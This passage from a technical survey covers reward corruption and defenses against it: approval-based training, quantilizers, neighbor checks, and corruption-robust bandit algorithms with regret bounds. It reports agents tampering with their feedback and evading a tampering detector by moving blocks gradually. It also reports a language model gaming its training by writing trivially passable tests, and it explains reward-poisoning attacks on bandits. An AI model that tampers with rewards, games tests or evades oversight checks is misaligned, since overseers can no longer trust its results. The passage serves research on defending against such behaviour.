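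Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples and its feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks, which it can push. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning tampered with the feedback in 78% of episodes and earned an average clean return of 1.0. Penalizing tampering flagged by a detector didn't help, because the agent learned to evade the detector by moving the blocks a little at a time. Policy-gradient learning from approval scores reduced tampering to 18% without decoupling and to 6% with decoupling, which earned a return of 13.7. An agent with feedback it could not alter also disturbed the blocks in 6% of episodes and earned 14.8.

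Most of the improvement thus came from the approval scores, which remove the incentive to set up future tampering. These scores came from a network trained on the clean rewards, so the supervisor was unusually reliable. Uesato and colleagues also consider their assumption about corruption too strong for many real settings. The assumption fails if an action raises only its own score, as when a robot persuades its supervisor that persuasion is good.

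*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) used approval to train language models. The method rewards each step for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be later, and ignores what actually happens later. In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were trivial to pass. Training with MONA gave lower measured rewards but better programs, as judged by separate high-quality tests. The method can't prevent a single action from misleading the overseer, and tampering over several steps can return if approval depends on actual outcomes.

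### Choosing at random among good states

The second remedy, a *quantilizer*, uses only the observed rewards. It visits every state, lists those with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one uniformly at random and stays there. Everitt and colleagues analyze it under the conditions of Theorem 16, where the learner can reach and stay in any state and high clean rewards are common.

Suppose there are n states, all risky. At least (1 − δ)n of them have a clean reward of δ or more. An adversary does the most damage by adding q worthless states to the list, so the learner picks a worthless one with probability at most q/((1 − δ)n). Otherwise it earns at least δ per step. Since no policy can earn more than 1 per step, its long-run average regret is at most

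1 − δ(1 − q/((1 − δ)n)).

A higher threshold guarantees a better reward in the honest states but shortens the list, which makes a false state more likely to be picked. To find the best compromise, let x = 1 − δ and c = q/n. The guaranteed reward is then (1 − x)(1 − c/x) = 1 + c − (x + c/x), which is largest at x = √c. With δ = 1 − √(q/n), the bound becomes

1 − (1 − √(q/n))².

| Share of corrupt states | Threshold δ | Bound on average regret |
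|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.06 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.53 |

With one corrupt state in 100, for example, at least ten states have a clean reward of 0.9 or more. The learner avoids the corrupt state with probability at least 0.9, so it earns at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 on average. In the 100-state example from the previous section, both standard learners lose 0.99 per step when two states are corrupt, while the bound on a quantilizer's loss is 0.26.

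These figures are averages over the random choice. A quantilizer that picks a false state stays there and may lose almost everything. Choosing a new state from the list every thousand steps would spread this risk without changing the average.

Random choice helps because the adversary can't prepare for it. Everitt and colleagues compare it to shuffling a list before sorting it, so that nobody can supply an order that makes the algorithm slow. If the corrupt states were placed at random, choosing at random wouldn't help.

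### Why ordinary exploration is not enough

Many learners already choose actions partly at random. An ε-greedy learner usually takes the action that looks best and occasionally takes a random one, while a softmax learner gives actions with higher estimated rewards a higher probability. Randomizing over actions is a problem when many of them lead to the same corrupt state.

Suppose one of 100 actions leads to an honest state with a reward of 0.99, and the other 99 lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a clean reward of 0. An ε-greedy learner that acts randomly 10% of the time reaches the honest state in 0.1% of steps. A softmax learner that gives all actions nearly equal probability reaches it in about 1%. A quantilizer picks each state with probability one half, because both have high observed rewards.

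The same problem arises in tasks where a learner has to keep moving to earn rewards. The learner must then choose among policies, and hundreds of high-scoring ones might all get their reward from the same corrupt state. The general quantilizer of Everitt and colleagues therefore looks for policies that get their observed rewards from separate sets of states, and it favors those whose reward comes from many states. If each policy earns at least δ on average from its own set, with each state contributing at least an equal share of δ, the quantilizer's regret is at most 1 − δ(1 − q/m), where m is the total number of states in these sets.

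This version is impractical because the learner has to evaluate every policy. With 25 states and five actions, there are 5²⁵ (about 3 × 10¹⁷) policies, even counting only those that always take the same action in a given state. The guarantee can also be weak. A robot that spends most of its time traveling between rewards collects little reward in any one state, so δ has to be small and the bound is close to 1.

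Everitt and colleagues tested the simple version on a 5-by-5 grid. One corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a clean reward of 0, one to four goal tiles had a reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had 0.1. The table shows the average clean reward over 100 runs of a million steps each.

| Learner | 1 goal | 2 goals | 4 goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
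| Q-learning with softmax | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

All three thresholds exclude the empty tiles and include the goals and the corrupt tile, so the choice of threshold should make no difference. A uniform choice among the included tiles would earn 0.45 with one goal, 0.6 with two and 0.72 with four. The results for two and four goals are close to these values. But with one goal, the quantilizers with the two higher thresholds ended up on the corrupt tile far more than half the time, the rate expected from a uniform choice.

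### Randomizing over what people would do

Jessica Taylor introduced quantilizers using a different distribution. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, explains that her version chooses at random from, say, the top 10% of actions, weighted by how likely a person is to take them. No action then becomes more than ten times as likely as it was for the person, so the expected harm is at most ten times as large. If one in 1,000 human actions would be disastrous, at most one in 100 of the quantilizer's actions would be. But the factor multiplies over successive choices and could reach 1,000 after three.

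Carey (2019) showed in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that this guarantee requires a limit on how far the measured reward can underestimate an action. Without such a limit, imitating people still has a guarantee, and so does maximizing the measured reward, but only if that reward can't overestimate an action by more than a fixed amount. In tests on a car simulation, a hopping robot and a pinball game, quantilizers earned more clean reward than learners that maximized a faulty score. They did better than imitation on the hopping robot when restricted to the top 1% of human demonstrations, but somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks.

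Developers face a similar choice with best-of-N sampling, where a model produces N answers and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. This selection makes no answer more than N times as likely as it was before, so the protection weakens as N grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that for a broad class of such methods, the clean reward first rises and then falls as selection becomes stricter, and that stopping at the right point avoids the fall.

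Softer selection has worked less well for robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested it with 75 candidate actions, making higher-scoring actions more likely to be chosen instead of always taking the top one. No single setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations under every type of scoring error, and the paper calls the benefit modest. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) still picks the language model's top-scoring answer, but first lowers the scores of unusual answers, on which the reward model is less reliable.

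### Finding false rewards by comparing neighbors

Mancuso and colleagues check a state's reward against those of neighboring states. They assume that the clean rewards of two states never differ by more than the distance between them, and that corrupt states violate this rule more than clean ones do. Their algorithm removes states in order of the size or number of their violations, largest first, until no violations remain. Under these assumptions, it finds exactly the corrupt states.

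The learner then gives each corrupt state the lowest reward consistent with the rewards of its uncorrupted neighbors. In one example grid, a corner shows a reward of 11 and is one step from a tile with a reward of 7. The corner's clean reward must therefore be at least 6, so the learner uses 6. If some optimal policy avoids all the corrupt states, a learner that maximizes these adjusted rewards finds an optimal policy.

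In two small grids, a standard learner pursued the false rewards and earned 48 points, while the corrected learner earned the maximum of 64. It needed about twice as many episodes as a learner that saw the clean rewards. In the second grid, the best route passed through corrupt states, so the guarantee did not apply, but the method still worked. In practice, the method mainly requires designers to supply a suitable measure of distance.

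### When the corrupter picks the learner's favorite states

The bound for quantilizers already allows for an adversary who knows the threshold and corrupts the states a learner would rank highest. It assumes that the adversary cannot predict the random choice and can corrupt at most q states, and the second assumption is harder to justify.

A quantilizer rarely picks one of four corrupt states if 1,000 honest states also have high rewards, but it picks a corrupt one half the time if only four honest states do. The number of corrupt states also depends on how the designers divide the world into states. If the robot's state includes the time of day to the nearest minute, one faulty shower becomes 1,440 corrupt states. Taylor's version avoids this problem by counting how often people take an action, provided they rarely take the harmful one.

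A learner that can rewire its own sensor might make every later state show the maximum reward. Everitt and colleagues leave this case open because their corruption function cannot change over time. They are more optimistic about the boat race, where going in circles scored only about 20% more than winning. A quantilizer that accepted a 20% lower score could choose among many winning routes.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that an adversary has reason to wait until the tests are over, so testing may not show how large q is. The adversary can also evade Mancuso and colleagues' method by raising the rewards of a whole neighborhood of states gradually, so that no state stands out.

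With decoupled feedback, a majority vote can fail if corruption depends on what a report is about rather than on where the learner is. A broken sensor affects everything the learner observes in one place, whereas someone promoting a restaurant will post false reviews of it wherever the learner might look and leave all other reviews alone. Only one restaurant's rating is false, but every place with such a review counts as corrupt, so the majority vote fails. A careful evaluation from a safe state would still reveal the restaurant's quality, because the learner can trust that one report over any number of others.

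## Choosing among a few actions with a limited corruption budget

An adversary with a limited corruption budget C eventually has to stop corrupting rewards, so a bandit learner that keeps trying every arm will see uncorrupted rewards again. Standard bandit algorithms still do badly because they soon stop trying arms that look poor.

### How a few false rewards defeat standard methods

Active arm elimination pulls all K arms in turn, records the average reward of each, and puts a confidence interval around it that very probably contains the arm's true average. After n pulls, the interval extends √(log(2KT/δ)/n) to either side, where δ is a small chance of error and log is the natural logarithm. The learner permanently discards an arm once its interval lies entirely below another's. With clean rewards, an arm whose true average is Δ below the best lasts for about (log T)/Δ² pulls. Each pull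 adds Δ to the regret, so the arm adds about (log T)/Δ in total.

The learner thus makes permanent decisions on little evidence. Lykouris and colleagues point out that corrupting about log T early rounds can make the learner discard the best arm. Suppose a platform has a million page views and two ads, which visitors click 60% and 50% of the time, and δ is 1%. An adversary makes every early view of the better ad look like a failure and every early view of the worse ad look like a click. The two ads' confidence intervals separate after 80 views of each. By then the adversary has changed only about 88 rewards, since the others would have come out that way anyway. The platform then shows the worse ad for the rest of the million views and loses about 100,000 clicks.

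Algorithms that never discard an arm are vulnerable too. UCB (upper confidence bound) always pulls the arm with the highest upper bound on its estimated reward, so it rarely returns to an arm that looks poor. In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) attacked UCB and ε-greedy with a strong adversary, which acts after seeing each pull. The attacker picks a poor arm as its target and makes it look best by lowering the reward whenever the learner pulls any other arm. A learner that is good at finding the best arm then pulls the others only about log T times, and the attacker has to corrupt the rewards from only those pulls. Raising the target's reward instead would take far more corruption, because the attacker would have to do it in almost every round.

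In a simulation with two arms, ε-greedy pulled the worse arm in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack and in 6 without it. UCB pulled the worse arm in all but two of ten million rounds under attack and in 156 without it. To succeed this completely against UCB, the attacker needs to make a large reduction at the start, which is possible because it may change a reward by any amount. If rewards must stay between 0 and 1, the attacker needs more rounds, as in the example of the two ads.

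Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, extended the attack to every learner whose regret is O(log T) on clean rewards. Their attacker does not need to know the learner's algorithm. It estimates each arm's average from the true rewards it intercepts, then uses these estimates, with a safety margin, to decide how much to lower the rewards of the non-target arms. The total corruption is again O(log T), and the learner pulls the target arm in all but a vanishing share of rounds. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) gives a lower bound on the corruption needed to attack UCB and an attack that matches it up to log log T factors.

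Liu and Shroff also let an attacker alter a stored batch of 1,000 rewards before the learner updates. The attack succeeded in all 1,000 trials against each of ε-greedy, UCB and Thompson sampling (which draws a plausible average for each arm at random and pulls the arm with the highest draw). The changes amounted to less than 10% of the size of the original rewards for ε-greedy, 2% for UCB and 5% for Thompson sampling.

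Liu and Shroff conclude that a real-time attack can defeat any good bandit algorithm. This holds only for a strong adversary like theirs, since a weak one would have to corrupt rewards in every round. A strong adversary needs O(log T) total corruption, but this bound hides a factor that depends on the learner. A more cautious learner pulls the arms the attacker wants it to avoid more often before abandoning them, and the attacker has to corrupt the reward from each of those pulls.

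### The least that corruption must cost

No defense can remove the harm entirely. Suppose two arms give rewards of exactly 0.6 and 0.5 in one case, and 0.5 and 0.6 in another. In every round, the adversary lowers the better arm's reward by 0.1. Both arms then give 0.5 in both cases, so the learner can't tell which arm is better until the budget C runs out, after C/0.1 rounds.

In each of these rounds, the learner loses 0.1 in one of the two worlds, because each arm is the wrong choice in one of them. The losses in the two worlds add up to 0.1 × C/0.1 = C, so at least one of them is C/2 or more. With C = 100, the learner can't tell the worlds apart for 1,000 rounds and loses at least 50 in one of them. Choosing at random doesn't help on average, and neither does knowing C and the adversary's plan.

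The total loss does not depend on the size of the gap. With a gap of 0.01, the adversary could hide the difference for 10,000 rounds, but the learner would lose a tenth as much in each. Every algorithm therefore has a worst-case regret of Ω(C), provided there are enough rounds to spend the budget. This argument needs only a weak adversary, which lowers the better arm's reward whether or not the learner pulls that arm. Gupta and colleagues' example of randomly swapped rewards, described earlier, gives the same lower bound for C up to T/2.

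So the best we can hope for is regret of about C plus the usual regret on clean rewards. Several algorithms come close to this in different ways.

### Wider confidence intervals

If the learner knows C, it can repair active arm elimination by widening the intervals. Corruption can shift the average of n rewards by at most C/n, so Lykouris and colleagues use a half-width of

√(log(2KT/δ)/n) + C/n.

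The interval now covers the true average even if the adversary has spent its whole budget on that arm. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner never discards the best arm.

In the example of the two ads, let C be 88. After 80 views of each ad, the half-width is about 0.5 + 88/80 = 1.6, so even the largest possible difference between the averages is too small to discard an ad. As views accumulate, the false rewards become a smaller share of the data. If the honest clicks arrive at their average rates, the platform discards the worse ad after about 12,700 views of each, compared with about 7,900 for an ordinary learner with clean data. The regret under attack is therefore about 1,270 clicks instead of 100,000.

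Each inferior arm adds regret of order (log(KT/δ))/Δ + C, where C is the corruption budget the learner assumes. The learner incurs the C term even when nothing is corrupted, so setting C too high adds unnecessary regret. If C is set below the actual corruption, the guarantee no longer applies.

This method also works against a strong adversary, because it doesn't depend on hiding anything from the adversary. Liu and Shroff's attack would still succeed eventually, but the wider intervals make the learner pull the other arms so often that the attacker runs out of budget first.

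### A race between fast and slow learners

Lykouris and colleagues avoid most of the extra regret that caution causes by running two copies of active arm elimination. In each round, a slow copy chooses the action with probability 1/C, and otherwise a fast copy does. Each copy learns only from its own rounds. A weak adversary can't tell which rounds the slow copy will get, so on average at most one unit of the corruption reaches it. With probability 99%, the slow copy receives less than 8 units, however large C is, so its confidence intervals need only a small allowance for corruption.

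When the slow copy discards an arm, the fast copy must discard it too. Suppose there are two arms and the adversary has tricked the fast copy into discarding the better one. The fast copy pulls the worse arm until the slow copy identifies it as worse and discards it. The fast copy then has no arms left, so the learner pulls the arm remaining in the slow copy, which is the better one. This correction takes about C times as many rounds as the slow copy needs by itself, so the regret also contains a factor of C.

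This version still requires knowing C. If C is unknown, the learner runs about log₂ T copies of the algorithm, called layers, and chooses layer ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ), giving any leftover probability to the first layer. Over a million rounds there are about 20 layers. If C is 100, the learner uses layer 7 in about one round out of 128, so that layer receives less than one unit of corruption on average. The learner doesn't need to know in advance that layer 7 is the right one. When a layer discards an arm, all lower-numbered layers discard it too, so mistakes in those layers last only until the first reliable layer has gathered enough data.

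With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret of this multi-layer race is

O( Σ (K·C·log(KT/δ) + log T)/Δᵢ · log(KT/δ) ),

where the sum covers every inferior arm i, with its gap Δᵢ. With no corruption, this is worse than the bound for UCB only by a logarithmic factor. The weakness is that C is multiplied by K and divided by the gap. If ten arms include nine with a gap of 0.1, each unit of corruption adds 10 × 90 = 900 to the bound, even before the logarithms.

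The race also depends on the adversary choosing its corruption before it sees which arm is pulled. Once the fast layers have discarded an arm, only slower layers pull it. A strong adversary that sees such a pull can tell that it came from a slower layer, and can corrupt only those rounds.

### BARBAR and second chances

Gupta and colleagues' algorithm, BARBAR (Bandit Algorithm with Robustness: Bad Arms get Recourse), removes the multiplication by 1/Δ. It never eliminates an arm and regularly discards old data.

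The algorithm divides time into epochs, each typically about four times as long as the one before. At the end of an epoch, it uses only that epoch's rewards to estimate each arm's gap to the best arm. In the next epoch, it pulls each arm a number of times proportional to 1/(estimated gap)², in random order. An arm with an estimated gap of 0.2 therefore gets a quarter as many pulls as one with an estimated gap of 0.1. A cap on pulls per arm, which quadruples each epoch, limits the effect of very small estimates.

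The random order protects arms that the learner seldom pulls. Suppose an epoch has 10,000 rounds and an arm with a gap of 0.2 gets only 100 of them. A weak adversary can't tell which 100 rounds those will be, so to hide the gap it has to raise the arm's reward by 0.2 in all 10,000, for a total corruption of 2,000. In the following epoch, the learner may wrongly pull the arm up to about 40,000 times and lose 8,000, which is only four times the total corruption. If the gap were 0.02, both the corruption and the loss would be a tenth as large. The learner then makes a fresh estimate, so the adversary has to corrupt the rewards again to keep the gap hidden.

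Summing over all epochs and arms gives a regret of

O( K·C + Σ (log T)/Δᵢ · log((K log T)/δ) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. Corruption now adds to the regret on clean rewards instead of multiplying it. Consider ten arms with gaps of √(K/T), a standard hard case in which regret is of order √(KT) even without an adversary. Over a million rounds this is about 3,200, so a corruption budget of about 300 leaves the order of the bound unchanged.

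The factor K comes from attacks on the best arm. Suppose the best arm always gives a reward of 1 and the others always give 0, and the adversary changes the best arm's reward to 0 throughout one epoch of about C rounds. All K arms then look equally good, so the learner pulls each of them roughly C times in the next epoch. It loses about (K − 1)C in reward, so a better analysis of this algorithm can't remove the factor K.

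Gupta and colleagues show that K disappears from the corruption term under some extra assumptions. For example, it is enough for the learner to know any one of C, the smallest gap, or the best arm's average reward. If all the corruption occurs at the beginning, the learner can simply run ordinary arm elimination and restart from scratch after rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. A restart soon after the corruption ends then discards all the corrupted data.

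The constants in BARBAR's proof are large. With two arms, a million rounds and δ = 1%, BARBAR pulls each arm about 10,600 times in the first epoch, regardless of the gap between their mean rewards. The theorem describes how regret grows over long periods, but it doesn't give a useful regret bound for an experiment of this size.

### One rule for honest and hostile rewards

The methods above start from an algorithm for uncorrupted rewards and add protection against corruption. Zimmert and Seldin (2018), in *Tsallis-INF*, instead started with an algorithm for an adversary who may choose every reward, and proved that it also performs very well when the rewards are uncorrupted.

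Tsallis-INF works with losses, where a reward of 0.7 is a loss of 0.3. Since the learner sees only the loss of the arm it pulls, it divides this loss by the probability with which it chose the arm. An arm chosen 1% of the time with a loss of 0.5 is credited with a loss of 50 in that round and 0 in most others, which is correct on average. Let Lᵢ be the total estimated loss of arm i. In round t, the basic version of the algorithm chooses arm i with probability

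wᵢ = t/(Lᵢ − x)²,

where x is the number below all the Lᵢ that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

An arm's probability is inversely proportional to the square of its distance from x, so it never reaches zero. When rewards are uncorrupted, an arm with gap Δ is about Δt behind after t rounds, so its probability is about t/(Δt)² = 1/(Δ²t). For a gap of 0.1, that is about 1% after 10,000 rounds. Summing the probabilities over T rounds gives (log T)/Δ² pulls and a regret of (log T)/Δ, the same order as for UCB. The algorithm does not need to estimate the gaps or check whether the rewards are corrupted.

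Zimmert and Seldin proved two kinds of bound for this one algorithm. Both measure regret on the observed rewards and take an average over the algorithm's random choices. If an adversary chooses all the rewards, this regret is at most 4√(KT) + 1. If the rewards are honest apart from a corruption budget C, it is

O( S + √(C·S) ), where S = Σ (log T)/Δᵢ.

The learner doesn't have to know C or T. The second bound assumes that a single arm is best before corruption, although experiments on uncorrupted rewards suggest that ties do no harm.

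A shortened version of the proof shows where the square root comes from. Let R be the regret on observed rewards and P the regret on clean ones, both averaged over chance. Masoudian and Seldin (2021), in *Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits*, use the fact that, apart from smaller terms, R is at most a constant b times the sum of √(wᵢ/t) over all rounds and inferior arms. We can write each term as √(Δᵢwᵢ) × √(1/(Δᵢt)). The sum of all the Δᵢwᵢ is P, and the sum of all the 1/(Δᵢt) is about S, so the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

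R ≤ b√(P·S).

The two kinds of regret differ by at most 2C, so P ≤ R + 2C ≤ b√(P·S) + 2C. Since b√(P·S) is at most P/2 + b²S/2, rearranging gives

P ≤ 4C + b²S.

The regret on clean rewards is therefore O(C + S). This matches the Ω(C) lower bound and removes the factor K from BARBAR's corruption term. Substituting this regret bound into R ≤ b√(P·S) gives the bound S + √(C·S) for observed rewards.

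The next table compares the corruption terms, without constants and logarithms, for C = 100 and ten arms, nine of which have a gap of 0.1. The largest possible regret over a million rounds is 100,000.

| Method | Does the learner need to know C? | Corruption term in the regret on clean rewards | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider intervals | Yes | K·C | 1,000 |
| Multi-layer race | No | K·C·Σ 1/Δᵢ | 90,000 |
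| BARBAR | No | K·C | 1,000 |
| Tsallis-INF | No | C | 100 |
| Lower bound for any method | – | C/2 | 50 |

Tsallis-INF has the best bound, but it applies to the average over many runs, while the bounds for the other three methods hold in almost every run.

Zimmert and Seldin also compared algorithms in simulations. With uncorrupted rewards averaging about one half, Tsallis-INF did only slightly worse than Thompson sampling and much better than standard UCB. They then made the rewards of all arms rise and fall together while keeping the gaps between arms fixed. In some of these environments, the regret of UCB and Thompson sampling grew almost linearly, while the regret of Tsallis-INF stayed logarithmic.

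### Why a √C bound doesn't contradict the lower bound

Zimmert and Seldin measure regret on observed rewards, while the lower bound applies to regret on clean rewards. A regret of order √(C·S) therefore does not contradict the lower bound, even when it is far below C/2.

In the two worlds with rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, both arms appear to give 0.5 while the learner cannot tell them apart. Each pull of the worse arm in those rounds loses 0.1 in clean rewards but nothing in observed rewards. With C = 10,000 and a million rounds, S is about 138. The bound on the loss in observed rewards is then about 1,200 plus a smaller term, ignoring constants, while the loss in clean rewards is at least 5,000 in one of the worlds.

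The √C bound therefore applies to a shop that actually receives less money whenever the adversary interferes. For a platform with fake clicks, the clean rewards matter, so the bound grows in proportion to C, as BARBAR's does.

Masoudian and Seldin improved the √C bound slightly by replacing log T with a logarithm that shrinks as C grows. This tightens the bound by a factor of roughly √(log T/log(T/C)), which is about 2.4 when C = 100,000 and T = 1,000,000. As C increases, their bound also changes smoothly into the √(KT) bound for fully adversarial rewards.

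### The price of logarithmic regret

A learner that does extremely well on clean problems must sometimes have regret of order C on corrupted ones, even when regret is measured on observed rewards. Theorem 4 of Lykouris and colleagues applies to any algorithm whose average regret is at most a constant times (log T)/Δ on every clean two-armed problem. For any two powers of T with exponents between 0 and 1, there is a C between them and a problem with corruption at most C on which the algorithm's regret is Ω(C) with constant probability as T grows.

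The proof uses how rarely such a learner pulls the arm it believes to be worse. Suppose arm 1 has an average reward of 0.4 and arm 2 has an average reward of 0.5. To keep its regret low, the learner can pull arm 1 only about log T times, up to a constant factor. We can divide the rounds between the two powers of T into about log T periods, each running from some round C to round 3C. In at least one of these periods, the learner therefore pulls arm 1 only a constant number of times on average.

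The adversary picks that period. Arm 1 really pays 0.6, but for the first C rounds the adversary makes it look as if it pays 0.4, and then stops. The learner checks arm 1 only a few times before round 3C, and with constant probability these rewards look as poor as before, so the learner doesn't notice the change.

Suppose C is 10,000 and the learner pulls arm 2 for all 30,000 rounds. Measured by observed rewards, the learner gains 1,000 over arm 1 in the first 10,000 rounds and loses 2,000 in the next 20,000, so its regret is about 1,000. The early gain counts because arm 1's observed rewards were lower than arm 2's in those rounds.

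Tsallis-INF has logarithmic regret on clean rewards, so the theorem applies to it. This is compatible with its √C bound, which applies to the average over runs. A run in which the learner switches to arm 1 right after round 10,000 has a regret of about −1,000 on observed rewards, since it did better than either arm would have done alone. Such lucky runs can offset unlucky ones, so the average stays small even though a fixed share of runs lose an amount of order C. Someone who runs the system only once could therefore lose that much despite the √C bound.

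The theorem no longer applies if a learner accepts somewhat higher regret in clean conditions. A second theorem of Lykouris and colleagues gives a nearly as strong lower bound for learners whose clean regret grows more slowly than log² T, but neither theorem covers learners whose clean regret grows as log² T or faster. Gupta and colleagues note that such a learner might still perform well on clean data and have a √T guarantee against heavy corruption. There is no such exception when regret is measured on clean rewards, because the two-world argument makes no assumption about how the learner behaves without an adversary.

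### Corrupted limits on what the learner may do

Some learners must also obey constraints. A platform might want to maximize clicks while keeping complaints about its ads below a certain rate, without knowing in advance how many complaints each ad causes. If an adversary can change the complaint rates without limit, no learner can guarantee that both its regret and its total excess complaints grow more slowly than T.

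Stradi, Kalupahana and colleagues (2026), in *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs*, apply the corruption budget C only to the complaint rates. C measures how far the average rates stray from fixed values over all rounds, while an adversary may choose the rewards freely. An algorithm from 2025 had already achieved regret and violations of Õ(√T + C), but its C also counted changes in the rewards, so the bound guaranteed nothing when the rewards varied without limit.

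If the platform can see after each round how every ad would have performed, the new algorithm keeps both regret and violations at Õ(√T + C) without needing C as an input. Violations here are the total excess over the limit, counting only the rounds that exceed it, so a round with few complaints doesn't offset a round with too many.

The result is weaker if the platform sees only the complaints about the ad it showed. The algorithm then first tries all ads equally often for about T^β rounds, where the designer chooses β. Its regret is Õ(T^β + C·T^(1−β)), and its violations are Õ(T^β + C) if β is at least one half. The table shows two choices of β for a million rounds and C = 100, again without constants and logarithms.

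| β | Regret | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 101,000 | 1,100 |
| 2/3 | 20,000 | 10,100 |

The longer trial period reduces regret to a fifth but allows about nine times as many violations. The algorithm does not need C as an input, but a designer needs at least a rough idea of C to choose β well.

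## Actions described by features: weighting doubtful observations

The methods in the previous section learn about each arm separately, which would take too long on a platform with 100,000 ads. A *linear bandit* describes each action by d numbers, called features. An ad might have one feature for how much it concerns sport and another for cooking. An action with features x has the average reward

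xᵀθ = x₁θ₁ + x₂θ₂ + … + x_dθ_d,

where θ is a list of d coefficients that the learner doesn't know. In a *contextual* linear bandit, the available actions also change from round to round, for example because the features describe the visitor as well as the ad.

When ads are described by features, a click on one cooking ad changes the learner's estimates for every cooking ad, including those the platform has never shown. Without corruption, a learner can achieve regret of order d√T regardless of the number of actions. But a false click changes all of these estimates too.

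### How a false reward spreads

OFUL, a standard algorithm for linear bandits, estimates θ by regression and keeps track of how much data it has on each combination of features. It stores a matrix V, which starts as the identity matrix and grows by xxᵀ whenever the learner takes an action x. The uncertainty of an action is

u(x) = √(xᵀV⁻¹x).

After n ads purely about sport, the uncertainty for another such ad is 1/√(1 + n), while the uncertainty for a pure cooking ad is still 1.

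Without corruption, the error in the estimated reward of any action x is very probably at most βu(x), where β is of order √d. OFUL takes the action with the highest estimated reward plus βu(x). The best action's true reward can't exceed this highest value, so the learner loses at most 2βu(x) in the round, where x is the action taken. Uncertainty falls as data accumulate, and over T rounds the squares u(x)² add up to at most about d log T. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the uncertainties add up to at most about √(dT), ignoring logarithms. Multiplying by β gives a regret bound of order d√T.

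If an adversary changes the reward of action x by c, the learner may have to raise β by |c|·u(x) to keep its error bounds valid. Since u(x) can be as large as 1, a corruption budget C may raise β by C and the regret bound by C√(dT). With ten features, a million rounds and C = 100, the increase in the regret bound is about 316,000, compared with a bound of 10,000 without corruption.

*When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (2021) proves a similar bound for LinUCB, an algorithm of the same type. The bound multiplies the corruption C by √T, so LinUCB's regret grows more slowly than T if C grows more slowly than √T.

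### Counting uncertain observations for less

The danger comes from observations with high uncertainty, because a single false reward there has little other data to outweigh it. He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, therefore gave such observations less weight. Their algorithm, CW-OFUL (confidence-weighted OFUL), counts each observation in the regression with weight

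w = min{1, α/u(x)},

where α is a threshold. The matrix V grows by w·xxᵀ instead of xxᵀ.

A corruption of c now raises the required β by at most |c|·w·u(x). Since w is at most α/u(x), the uncertainty cancels and the increase is at most |c|·α. All the corruption together adds at most αC, whichever actions the adversary corrupts. Setting α = √d/C makes this bound √d, so β stays of the same order as without an adversary.

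Here is an example with two features, sport and cooking, and C = 14, which makes α about 0.1. The platform has sports data with a total weight of 99 and no data on cooking. The uncertainty is therefore 0.1 for a pure sports ad and 1 for a pure cooking ad. The platform shows a cooking ad with an average reward of 0.5, and an adversary changes the observed reward from 0.5 to −0.5.

| | Without weighting | With weighting |
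|---|---|---|
| Weight of the observation | 1 | 0.1 |
| Estimated cooking coefficient, true reward | 0.25 | 0.045 |
| Estimated cooking coefficient, false reward | −0.25 | −0.045 |
| Change caused by the corruption | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Uncertainty afterwards | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Change divided by uncertainty | 0.71 | 0.095 |

The estimates are below 0.5 even with the true reward because the regression starts from zero and has only one observation. Without weighting, the false reward lowers the estimate for every pure cooking ad by 0.5 and reduces the learner's uncertainty. With weighting, the estimate hardly moves and the uncertainty stays high, so the learner has a reason to try cooking ads again.

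The last row of the table shows how much the corruption adds to the β the learner needs. If the adversary had instead changed the reward of a sports ad by 1, that observation would have had full weight, but the sports estimate would have moved by only 0.01. Dividing that change by the uncertainty again gives just under 0.1. The weights limit the effect of a false reward to the same amount everywhere.

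### Why the regret is d√T + dC

A drawback of weighting is that true rewards also count for less. In this example, the learner needs about 180 sports ads to reach a total weight of 99.

He and colleagues calculate the price by separating the rounds with full weight from the others. In rounds with w = 1, the uncertainties add up to about √(dT) as before, and multiplying by β gives d√T. In the other rounds, w = α/u(x), so we can write

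u(x) = w·u(x)²/α.

The weighted squares w·u(x)² still add up to about d, ignoring logarithms. The uncertainties in these rounds therefore add up to at most about d/α = √d·C, and multiplying by β gives dC. The total regret is

Õ(d√T + dC).

In the example with ten features, a million rounds and C = 100, the corruption term falls from 316,000 to 1,000. If every inferior action is worse than the best one by at least Δ, the algorithm's regret is also Õ(d²/Δ + dC).

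*Stochastic Linear Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Bogunovic, Losalka and colleagues, 2020) gives an earlier algorithm that avoids high uncertainty differently. It plays a planned mixture of actions that covers all the features, then discards those that look clearly worse, with an allowance for C. Its corruption term is d^(3/2)·C. The algorithm needs a fixed, finite list of actions that it can repeat, whereas CW-OFUL also works when the available actions change from round to round. Researchers have since adapted CW-OFUL's weights to tasks with many steps and to learning from comparisons, as later sections explain.

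### Why the factor d is unavoidable

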